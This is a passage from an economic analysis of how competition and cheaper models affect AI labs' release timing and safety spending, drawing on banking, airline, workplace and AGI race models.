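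The last assumption matters a great deal. If every later model also slips by 60 days, the lab is permanently 60 days behind, and market growth no longer makes up for any of the loss. Suppose three equal labs each have 27% of the market and one falls behind. Under the same demand model, its share would drop to about 19% if it were 60 days behind and 16% if it were 90. It would lose 30% or 42% of its sales, respectively, for as long as it stayed behind.

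The hypothetical lab's three-month delay would cost less than the $360 million in gross profit estimated earlier, because the new model wouldn't have kept earning $120 million a month. In a market of constant size, with its share falling 7% a week, the model would earn about $396 million over its lifetime if released now and $193 million if released 90 days later. The delay would cost about $203 million, or about half of what the model would earn if released now.

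A lab can also use the delay to give computer-security defenders access to a new model before the public. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this head start and finds that it can be worth the cost of the delay.

### How competition changes the timing of releases

Labs choose their release dates with their rivals in mind. In the theory of Zhang and colleagues, each release has a fixed cost, which includes safety work and evaluation, so a lab waits until its improvement is large enough to justify it. A more expensive safety process therefore leads to fewer releases, each with a bigger jump in capability.

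The authors then simulated two identical labs. Every month, each lab either pays to release a model at the current frontier or lets its existing model age. They compared the result with two alternatives, one in which the labs maximize their joint profit and one in which a planner maximizes profits plus the benefit to buyers.

| Cost of a release, as a share of yearly market revenue | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4% | 6% |
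|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases per lab per year, competing labs | 6 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Releases per lab per year, maximizing joint profit | 4 | 3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Releases per lab per year, planner | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 |

In the simulation, competing labs never release in the same month. They take turns leapfrogging each other because a lab gains more market share by getting ahead than it loses by falling behind. In the demand estimates, a lab with 27% of the market would rise to 46% if it moved 0.3 units ahead, about three and a half months of progress, and drop to 14% if it fell equally far behind. At release costs between 1% and 3%, the simulation doesn't settle into a stable pattern of this kind.

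At the lowest cost, competition shortens the gap between a lab's releases from three months to two. Both labs would earn more if they agreed to slow down, but either could then gain by breaking the agreement.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that labs release models less often than would be best for society, because buyers gain more from better models than labs can charge for. Their calculation shows that delays hurt users, but it leaves out any harm a model might do. Including serious accidents could easily reverse the conclusion.

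### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models two firms that each have a new AI system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system now or wait one period.

A firm that releases now learns whether its system is safe. If the system causes a catastrophe, the firm can withdraw it but pays for part of the damage. A firm that waits can test its system first, though the test may miss a danger, and can also learn from its rival's release, because similar systems tend to be safe or unsafe together. But if the rival's system proves safe, the rival keeps more than half of the market.

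These two examples use the paper's formulas with illustrative numbers. Serving the whole market with a safe system earns a profit of 1 per period, and a catastrophe costs a firm 1 if it is alone in the market. The two systems are either both safe or both unsafe.

- **Strong lead, perfect test:** the systems have a 55% chance of being unsafe, the test catches every danger, and a firm that releases first keeps 80% of the market.
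- **Weak lead, imperfect test:** the chance is 60%, the test catches 70% of dangers, and a firm that releases first keeps 60%.

| A firm's expected profit if | Strong lead, perfect test | Weak lead, imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| both release now | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| both wait | 0.225 | 0.05 |
| it releases and the rival waits | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| it waits and the rival releases | 0.09 | 0.16 |

When the lead is strong and the test is perfect, each firm does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. Both therefore release untested systems and earn less than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

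When releasing first brings little advantage and the safety test is imperfect, each firm does better by waiting, because its rival's release would reveal for free whether its own system is safe. So both wait, although both would earn more by releasing.

In a middle case of the first example, where the first firm keeps 70% of the market, each firm wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, whether that is releasing or waiting. Choi and colleagues find that this fear of missing out greatly widens the range of conditions in which firms may release too early. Here, a believable promise from both firms to wait would be enough to prevent an early release.

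Two firms are more likely to release too early when the first mover has a large advantage and their systems are similar. Similarity matters because if one system is safe, the other probably is too, so the firms will end up competing and a head start is worth more. Firms are more likely to hold back and watch each other when the danger is greater and the advantage of going first is small. If the danger is great enough, neither firm releases an untested system or wants the other to.

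Holding back is a mistake only if the goal is to maximize the firms' joint profit. Choi and colleagues show that when the potential damage to society is very large and both periods matter about equally, society is best off if both firms wait.

The race to the bottom arises only if releasing an untested system would lose money on average in the first period. In the examples, that requires the system to be more likely unsafe than safe. If a catastrophe would cost a firm 99 times its profit, the threshold would be a 1% risk. If labs think the risk is below the threshold, or expect to pay for little of the damage, they will release at once and have no joint reason to wait. The conflict is then mainly between the labs and everyone else, and an agreement that served only the labs' interests wouldn't fix it.

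The theory also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. A closed lab can usually do this by switching off access, but a developer can't recall open weights once people have downloaded them.

The size of the first mover's advantage in practice depends on the customers. It looks small on OpenRouter, where a new frontier version typically becomes one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of arriving. Companies that have built their software around one model are harder to win over. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models to reduce the advantage, so cheap models might weaken this particular reason to rush.

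In an extension of this theory, competition lowers the firms' profits as well as splitting the market between them. Each firm then has less reason to release an untested system early, so early releases happen under fewer conditions. But where the first-mover advantage is fairly strong, the firms' joint interest in releasing early falls even faster, so the race to the bottom, in which both firms release early and regret it, covers a wider range of conditions.

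## Whether companies with thinner profits take more risks

If cheaper models reduce a frontier lab's expected profits, the lab has less to lose from a disaster and may take less care. Economists have studied this effect in banking for decades, and there is also evidence from airlines, factories and mines.

### How much a company spends to protect its own value

Suppose a company is worth V and a disaster would wipe it out. If it spends s on safety in a year, the chance of a disaster that year is h₀e^(−ks), where h₀ is the chance with no safety spending and k measures how well the spending works. The company wants the lowest possible total of spending and expected loss:

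s + V · h₀e^(−ks)

It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which happens when k·h₀·V·e^(−ks) = 1. Solving for s gives

s = ln(k·h₀·V)/k

The table uses invented numbers, with h₀ = 0.2, k = 0.5 and money in billions of dollars. Each extra billion of spending then removes 39% of the remaining risk.

| Loss the company counts | Safety spending | Remaining chance of disaster |
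|---|---|---|
| 500 (its own value, after a fall by half) | 7.8 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 (its own value) | 9.2 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (losses to everyone) | 18.4 | 0.002% |

Halving the company's value cuts its safety spending by only 15% but doubles the chance of disaster. The risk doubles because what remains after safety spending is 1/(kV), which is inversely proportional to the company's value, V. Judging by the safety budget alone can therefore miss a large change in risk.

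Ignoring harm to others matters far more than thin profits. A company that counted everyone's losses would spend twice as much on safety and run a hundredth of the risk. Even a very profitable lab would spend too little by this standard.

These results depend on how quickly the returns to safety spending diminish, which nobody knows for AI. If doubling the spending only halved the risk, halving the company's value would cut spending by 29% and raise the risk by 41%.

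The formula also assumes that the company can raise the money it wants to spend on safety. If the company worth $1,000 billion could raise only $5 billion for safety, its risk would be 1.6%, about eight times what it would choose. A shortage of cash can therefore increase risk more than a fall in value does, though the two often occur together.

V is the value of future profits, so a lab such as Anthropic can report an operating loss and still have a lot at stake. Cheaper models would weaken its reasons to be careful mainly by making investors and managers doubt its future profits.

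### When a company can't pay for the damage

Courts can give a company a reason to avoid harming others by making it pay for the harm it causes. But they can't collect more than the company has, and limited liability caps shareholders' losses at what they invested. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof" problem. A company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to be careful or to buy insurance, and too much reason to engage in dangerous activities.

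Suppose a disaster would leave the company's business intact but cause $400 billion of damage to other people, which courts order the company to pay. With the same h₀ and k, a company worth $1,000 billion or $500 billion could pay in full, so it would spend $7.4 billion on safety and leave a 0.5% risk of disaster. A company worth $100 billion could lose only $100 billion, so it would spend $4.6 billion and leave a 2% risk.

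If a company is fully liable for the harm it causes, thinner profits don't change how much risk it takes until it is worth less than the damage it could cause. Every company is worth less than the damage from a $100 trillion disaster.

### Airline accidents

US airlines have had to report both their finances and their accidents for decades, so they offer some of the best data. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accident rates of 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins a year earlier. Accidents can reduce profits, and using the earlier margin avoids mistaking that effect for a cause. Rose also adjusted for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes over time that affected every airline.

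When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), its expected accident rate was 7.4% lower, at 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. That estimate narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but the estimate was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time. This counts against the explanation that some managers are good at both making money and avoiding accidents.

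The link seemed strongest at the smaller airlines in the sample, where one extra percentage point of margin went with 2% to 3% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect at the largest airlines, though the accident data were too limited to prove that size mattered. The difference by size was clear in data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, where one extra point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines but slightly more at large ones. Incident reports are a weaker measure of safety than accidents, since careful airlines may report more of what goes wrong.

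Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may supervise them more tightly. These explanations have very different implications for AI labs, but the data can't distinguish between them.

Later studies are less consistent. *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* (Raghavan and Rhoades, 2005) used a longer record and again found more accidents where profits were lower. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (Khadivar, Murphy and Walker, 2024) found the same across 372 airlines in 70 countries. It also found fewer accidents at airlines with stable leadership and well-qualified directors.

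Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez (2024), in *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents*, studied 94 US airlines from 1991 to 2018. Most airlines have no accidents in most quarters, so they used a model that treats the chance of having any accident separately from the number of accidents. More profitable airlines were more likely to have no accidents, and their accidents killed fewer people. But among airlines that did have accidents, the more profitable ones had a higher expected number. A standard model of the kind Rose used showed more accidents at more profitable airlines, the opposite of Rose's result.

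A few extreme values may have affected this study's results, because only 11 airlines had any deaths to analyse and the data include a profit margin of about 5,000%. The study's review of earlier work lists six studies that found a link between profits and safety and four that didn't, but one of the four was about whether safety improves financial results, which is a different question.

Risk may not rise steadily as profits fall. Peter Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit target, according to his university, BYU. Each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Madsen attributes this to managers taking risks, often without realizing it, to meet a goal that is within reach. Pérez-Granja and colleagues' data show a similar pattern, with the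 most accidents expected at airlines with middling margins.

Low profits probably made smaller airlines somewhat less safe, but the evidence for large airlines is weak. It is also unclear whether competition made the whole industry more dangerous. Rose saw no rise in accident risk after the US government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, but Raghavan and Rhoades, using data to 2002, report that accidents per departure had been increasing.

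### Injuries at companies short of cash

A low margin can mean that a company is short of money or that it is badly managed. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tried to isolate the effect of money by studying events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. They matched US government injury records for individual workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the parent companies' accounts.

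| Event | Workplaces affected | Estimated change in injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad | Those of companies with foreign profits | −8.7% |
| Credit freeze of 2007–08 | Those of companies with a lot of debt falling due | +11.9% |
| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | −8.4% |

Each figure is scaled to a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, a gain in the first and last rows and a loss in the middle one. Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate how much cash each event provided or took away, so the sizes are rough. The credit-freeze comparison is the least reliable, because injury rates at the two groups of workplaces were already moving differently before the crisis. The oil comparison covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. But the three events were largely unrelated, so it is unlikely that some hidden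 factor produced the same pattern each time.

Debt had a similar effect. Companies with a debt-to-assets ratio one standard deviation higher had 5.6% more injuries the following year. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports their view, finding that safety gets worse after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders gain the power to push for cost cuts.

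Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. Companies that aren't short of money can cut it too. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. US investigators blamed it partly on a decision not to replace a worn valve, made under pressure to reduce costs. BP was one of the world's most profitable companies at the time, but the refinery's budget was tight.

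Mines provide evidence that high profits can also make work more dangerous. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and safety violations at US metal mines increased substantially when world metal prices rose in the short term. A higher price gives a mine more money for safety, but it also raises the value of the output lost during each hour of repairs or training. When a mine's cash flow improved without any change in the value of its output, injuries fell.

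Suppose a mine produces 10 tonnes of metal an hour and makes $1,000 on each tonne. Stopping for a day-long safety inspection costs it $240,000 in lost profit. If the price rises and the profit per tonne triples, the same inspection costs $720,000. If the mine instead received the same extra money as a lump sum, the inspection would still cost $240,000.

### Banks and the value of staying open

The theory that thin profits encourage risk is most developed for banks. A bank's charter value, or franchise value, is the value of the future profits it can earn only by staying open. In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz argue that competition reduces this value until banks prefer to gamble.

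An example with invented numbers illustrates their reasoning. A bank takes $100 in deposits and has no money of its own. Safe loans return 10%. Risky loans have an 80% chance of returning 14% and a 20% chance of losing 20%, so they return only 7.2% on average. If the risky loans fail, an insurer repays the depositors and the regulator closes the bank. The owners discount future profits at 10% a year.

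| | Bank pays depositors 6% | Bank pays depositors 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Profit this year from safe loans | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| Expected profit this year from risky loans | $6.40 | $4.00 |
| Extra profit from gambling | $2.40 | $3.00 |
| Value of future profits | $40.00 | $10.00 |
| Expected loss of future profits from gambling | $8.00 | $2.00 |

When the bank pays depositors 6%, gambling gains the owners $2.40 and costs them $8.00, so they make safe loans. When competition for deposits pushes the rate up to 9%, gambling gains them $3.00 and costs them only $2.00, so they gamble. The loans are the same in both cases, but at 9% the owners have less to lose.

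A regulator can require a bank's owners to put in more of their own money, which they would lose if the bank failed. But Hellmann and colleagues point out that this capital is expensive, so the requirement also reduces the bank's future profits and therefore the value of staying open. Regulators can still prevent gambling this way, but only by requiring an inefficiently large amount of capital.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used the same idea to explain why American banks got into so much trouble in the 1980s, after deposit insurance had seemed to work well for about half a century. The insurance charged every bank the same rate regardless of risk, so banks had always had a reason to gamble. Keeley argued that competition had since increased and reduced the banks' charter values. In a sample of 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986,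 described in Keeley's 1988 working paper, banks took more risk and held less capital as their charter values fell.

Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, found that between 1986 and 2003 charter value restrained risk strongly at first and more weakly later, even though average charter values had risen. They think that higher capital and stricter supervision had partly replaced charter value as a restraint. If so, a company's own value matters most for safety when nothing else limits the risks it takes.

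Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, dispute the whole theory. They call the evidence "mixed" and argue that banks with little competition charge more for loans, which leaves borrowers closer to bankruptcy and more inclined to take risks themselves. More competition could therefore make a bank's loans safer. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007), in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, tested this on about 2,500 US banks and 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialized countries, and found that banks facing more competition were less likely to fail.

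But cheaper loans bring in less interest from the borrowers who repay, and banks use that interest to cover their losses. The net effect could go either way.

Simple comparisons between markets can't settle the argument. A prosperous town attracts new banks and also borrows more, whether or not competition has any effect, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, avoided this problem by studying a nineteenth-century American rule that required anyone opening a national bank in a town of more than 6,000 people to have twice as much capital as in a smaller town. Towns just above and just below the line were otherwise alike, but new banks could enter the smaller ones more easily. Banks in the smaller towns lent more and the local economy grew more, but the banks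 also took more risk and defaulted more often. Deposit insurance can't explain the result, because the United States had no federal deposit insurance then.

Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, reached a similar conclusion for modern banks by isolating changes in competition that the banks hadn't caused. Stronger competition reduced banks' profits and charter values, led them to offer riskier services and raised their overall risk. These two studies have better designs than most of the earlier work, and both support Keeley's view.

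### How far this applies to AI labs

Boyd and de Nicoló's objection mostly doesn't apply to AI, because it depends on borrowers becoming safer when loans get cheaper, and a lab's models don't become less dangerous when customers pay less for them. The basic argument about the value of staying open does apply to labs, but their circumstances differ in several ways from those of airlines, factories and banks.

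Airlines and factories have enough accidents for researchers to measure how risk changes with profits. Madsen's data included 915 airline accidents, and American workers suffer more than 3.5 million injuries and illnesses a year. No AI model has caused the kind of catastrophe that frontier labs' safety work is mainly meant to prevent, so nobody can make the same measurement for that risk. A lab could also weaken its testing for years without anything visible going wrong. If companies cut safety because its benefits are slow and hard to measure, as Cohn and Wardlaw argue, work on preventing rare catastrophes should be even more vulnerable to cuts than work on preventing factory injuries.

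Airlines and banks also have experienced regulators with the power to inspect them and, for banks, to close them down. Rose's weak results for large airlines and Furlong and Kwan's later results for banks may both reflect this supervision. AI labs have no comparable regulator yet, so Anthropic and OpenAI may not behave like large airlines even though they are large companies. The comparison is encouraging if large airlines were different because they had easy access to money, but not if the reason was oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration.

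AI also puts different people at risk. Airline passengers can choose another airline and workers can demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, so the company bears part of the cost of being unsafe. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs a company about $99,000, though they advise treating that figure with caution. By contrast, most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have bought anything from the lab whose model helped to cause it. Banks are a closer comparison, because insurers, taxpayers and the wider economy bear much of the loss when they fail. The American savings and loan crisis cost an estimated $180 billion.

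A large enough catastrophe would also hurt a lab's owners and staff, which gives them a reason to be careful that a failing bank's owners don't have. But each of them would still weigh only a tiny part of the total harm.

How executives are paid and supervised may also affect how much risk a company takes. Corbae and Levine find that rules that make bank executives care more about their bank's long-run value offset some of the risk that competition adds. At an AI lab, similar rules would give executives more reason to avoid losses, but only up to the value of the lab itself. A focus on long-run value can even encourage executives to rush if most of that value depends on being first to more capable AI.

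The mining evidence may be most relevant to a lab whose models are in heavy demand. Such a lab has plenty of revenue, but each week of testing costs it more because its engineers and chips are worth more in other uses. Money from investors is closer to a windfall, because it pays for safety work without making delay more expensive. Cheaper rivals would reduce both a lab's money for testing and the cost of stopping to test, and in the mines the cost of stopping mattered more.

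## How the prize for being first changes the choice between speed and safety

If a frontier lab stops for a safety check, a rival may use the time to finish first, and the lab may never recover what it loses. Economists have built several models of how the prize for winning such a race affects the care competitors take. Most of the models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. They rely on assumed numbers and leave out a lot, but they help distinguish a fall in labs' earnings from a fall in the gap between the winner's earnings and the losers'.

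### Skimping on safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, so e measures how much worse it is to lose than to win.

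Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If a team cuts safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by an amount proportional to 1/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the chance of avoiding disaster and e is how much better winning is than losing if there is no disaster. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The gain from cutting safety equals the expected loss at s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

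Armstrong and colleagues' formula implies which changes in profits would matter, though they don't discuss such changes. The table is for two teams with μ = 1 and assumes a disaster leaves both with nothing.

| Winner earns | Loser earns | e | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.80 | 38% |
| 50 | 10 | 0.80 | 38% |
| 60 | 20 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |

Halving both teams' profits doesn't change how safe the race is, but halving the winner's advantage, from 80 to 40, makes it safer. If cheaper models wiped out the loser's business without affecting the winner's, the race would become more dangerous.

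In the earlier formula for safety spending, by contrast, halving a company's value doubled its chance of disaster, because safety cost a fixed number of dollars. Here, a team gives up some chance of winning to be safer, and that chance is worth less when profits are lower. If a disaster also killed the teams' own members, lower profits would make both teams more careful, because that loss wouldn't shrink along with profits.

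Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's skill. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows either's skill, 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if each knows both. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of a journal article, shows that this result depends on even the smallest lead guaranteeing victory. When luck matters more, it is often safer for teams to know each other's skill than to know only their own, and teams generally have less reason to cut corners on safety.

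### More firms and the same resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, that the race gets riskier because firms try to outpace one another.

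Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. Above it, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an invented example with two firms, the winner gains 100 if AGI causes no catastrophe, each firm loses 100 if it does, and the chance of catastrophe is 60% whoever wins. The winner expects 40 − 60 = −20, so both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI. But each still does better by racing, because it expects −40 with an even chance of winning and −60 if it drops out while its rival continues.

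More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also reduce the risk of catastrophe when the number of firms is below the critical size, because the firms put some of the resources into safety, but they increase the risk when the number is above it.

If lower profits left labs with fewer resources, AGI would arrive later, but the risk of catastrophe would rise on one side of the critical size and fall on the other. This is an inference, since the theory is about resources in general, not profits. It is also unclear which side today's frontier labs are on. UChicago Harris suggests that the theory helps explain why some AI leaders warn about catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. That behaviour fits a market above the critical size, but it also fits leaders who believe their own lab is safer than the others.

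Lower profits could also change the number of competitors. Sutton's theory of industrial concentration suggests that the weakest frontier labs would drop out, which by this reasoning would make the race safer. But the progress in open-weight models that cuts the labs' profits also brings more developers close to the frontier.

### Deploying at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies the final decision to deploy AGI. Two players compete, and whichever deploys first is the leader. AGI is worth V and is safe with probability p. If it is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value. The leader pays a deployment cost I, and each player loses D in a catastrophe.

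- The leader expects (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I.
- The follower expects SpV − (1 − p)D.

The expected damage, (1 − p)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect that choice. Leading is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)p), however bad the catastrophe would be. But the leader expects to make money only if V is above (I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect a loss.

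With p = 0.8, I = 10, D = 200 and S = 0, the region runs from 12.5 to 62.5. Doubling the damage to 400 raises the upper end to 112.5 and leaves the lower end unchanged. In this model, a worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of cases in which players deploy at an expected loss, without deterring anyone.

The same numbers show what a smaller prize would do, which Tan doesn't calculate.

| Value of AGI | Leader expects | Follower expects | Better choice |
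|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | −40 | Lead |
| 50 | −10 | −40 | Lead |
| 10 | −42 | −40 | Follow |

Halving the prize from 100 to 50 turns a profitable deployment into a losing one, but the player still deploys. The prize would have to fall by seven eighths before following became the better choice.

Sharing the prize has a much larger effect. If the follower gets a quarter of the value, the threshold above which the player deploys rises from V = 12.5 to V = 25. At a share of about 44%, the threshold reaches 112.5 and the suicide region disappears, because deployment is then also worthwhile for the two players combined. Tan proposes a profit-sharing agreement to achieve this. Competition that let a second-placed lab keep nearly half the market might have a similar effect.

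A lab that thinks it is safer than its rival has another reason to deploy first. If it believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance, deploying first reduces its expected damage by 5% of 200, or 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the lab would deploy for any commercial prize above zero, and lower profits would not slow it down.

The expected damage cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys at once with the same risk. If waiting made the rival more likely to wait too, it would lower the chance of catastrophe, and the size of the damage would matter again. Tan cites a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage, but argues that this result holds only before a race starts.

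### When two firms hold back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which two firms can respond to each other. At every moment, each firm sees how capable the other is and chooses how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' full speed. The safety level could represent the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay at or below this level. If either firm's capabilities exceed it, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

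A firm with capability A₁, whose rival has capability A₂, earns profit at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

where α measures how quickly its own progress raises its profit and β how quickly its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, profits grow when both firms advance together.

Suppose one unit of capability is a year of full-speed progress, α is 0.4, β is 0.3 and g is 0.5. A year of a firm's own progress then raises its profit by 49%, and a year of its rival's progress lowers it by 26%. What the firms do depends on the hazard above the safety level, which is constant in this example:

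- **Below (1 − g)(α − β), or 5% a year, they race.** Profits grow five points a year faster when both firms race than when both stay at the safety level, and the hazard isn't large enough to outweigh that.
- **Between 5% and 20%, they may race or hold back.** Both would prefer to hold back, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down, because the result depends on how the other responds.
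- **Above (1 − g)α, or 20% a year, permanent racing breaks down.** A leader that slows to the safety level gives up 20 points of growth a year, and avoiding the hazard for a while is worth more than that, even if its rival never slows.

A yearly risk of disaster that is low enough for firms to race may still be very high for everyone else. If two racing firms together create a 4% risk each year, they have a 33% chance of causing a disaster within ten years.

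The level of profit doesn't appear in these cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) explain why in *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper that models firms as unable to restart once they stop. A firm weighs the percentage by which further progress would raise its profit against the hazard. A company earning $1 billion and one earning $100 billion would therefore make the same choice if progress raised both their profits by 30%.

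Fudenberg and Koh don't study cheaper models, but their formulas give different answers for different kinds of fall in profits.

| Change | Firms only race below | Permanent racing breaks down above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% |
| All profits halve, including gains and losses from progress | 5% | 20% |
| Profits halve, but gains and losses from progress stay the same in dollars | 10% | 40% |
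| Profits stay the same, but gains and losses from progress halve | 2.5% | 10% |

The third row is the worrying one because cheaper rivals could make labs less willing to hold back, even while reducing what they earn. In the earlier pricing example, a better free model reduced the frontier lab's profit but not its dollar gain from improving its own model, so that gain became a larger percentage of profit. The last row is closer to what happens if rivals quickly copy each improvement.

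Profits could also affect g, which the theory treats as fixed. Labs pay for a good deal of alignment research, so lower profits could slow safety progress. If g fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the cutoffs would rise to 7.5% and 30%, and firms facing a hazard of 6% a year could no longer sustain a slowdown.

Secrecy also makes it harder for labs to hold back. Labs use new models internally before they release them, so a lab could speed up for months before its rivals noticed. With a discount rate of 25% a year and a hazard of 6%, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that a joint slowdown lasts only if rivals would notice within about four months. At a hazard of 10%, they can take as long as 22 months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who follow a lab's internal progress could help rivals notice sooner.

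### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster three competing labs would go than labs under a common rule. The race covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive.

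If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize worth W. A lab's chance of winning depends on when it finishes compared with the others. In a race between three labs, a one-year lead over both rivals raises a lab's chance from 33% to 55%.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
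| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Finishing early doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that maximizes the labs' joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an assumption. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% on research. The other rows show what would change if those numbers were right.

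To explain the gap, Gan asks how much a month of delay has to reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the answer is 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for receiving profits a month later. For a racing lab it is about 8.3 points, made up of three parts:

- The same 0.25 points for the later profits.
- Another 0.50 points for what Gan calls the hazard externality. A lab that speeds up endangers all three labs' businesses but counts only the danger to its own, so it demands three times as large a benefit before it will wait.
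- A further 7.5 points for the contest, because a lab that waits alone is less likely to win the prize.

Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. But if the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The average of the two orders is 65%. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%. The contest is clearly important in this model, but the 91% figure depends on a high starting risk, the order of removal, and Gan's decision to make the contest strong enough to explain the assumed speed.

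Gan shows how the result changes with the prize's share of the labs' total value, W/(W + 3B). The link between this finding and the changes in profit in this table is an inference.

| Change | Prize's share of total value | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize falls by two thirds | 25% | 29 months | 49% |
| Each lab's other business loses two thirds of its value | 75% | 15 months | 81% |
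| Both fall by two thirds | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

A smaller prize slows the labs down considerably. If cheaper models hurt the labs' ordinary business without shrinking the prize, the labs would race as fast as they could. That scenario seems quite plausible, because cheap models compete with the products labs sell now, while the prize goes to whoever leads in AI that nobody has built yet.

In Gan's model, labs' payoffs exclude the revenue they earn from customers during the takeoff period. A lab therefore gains nothing by moving chips from research to customers, although a real lab would earn revenue by doing so. That revenue is a reason to slow down, and lower margins would weaken that reason. Gan covers how labs divide computing power between customers and research in a separate paper.

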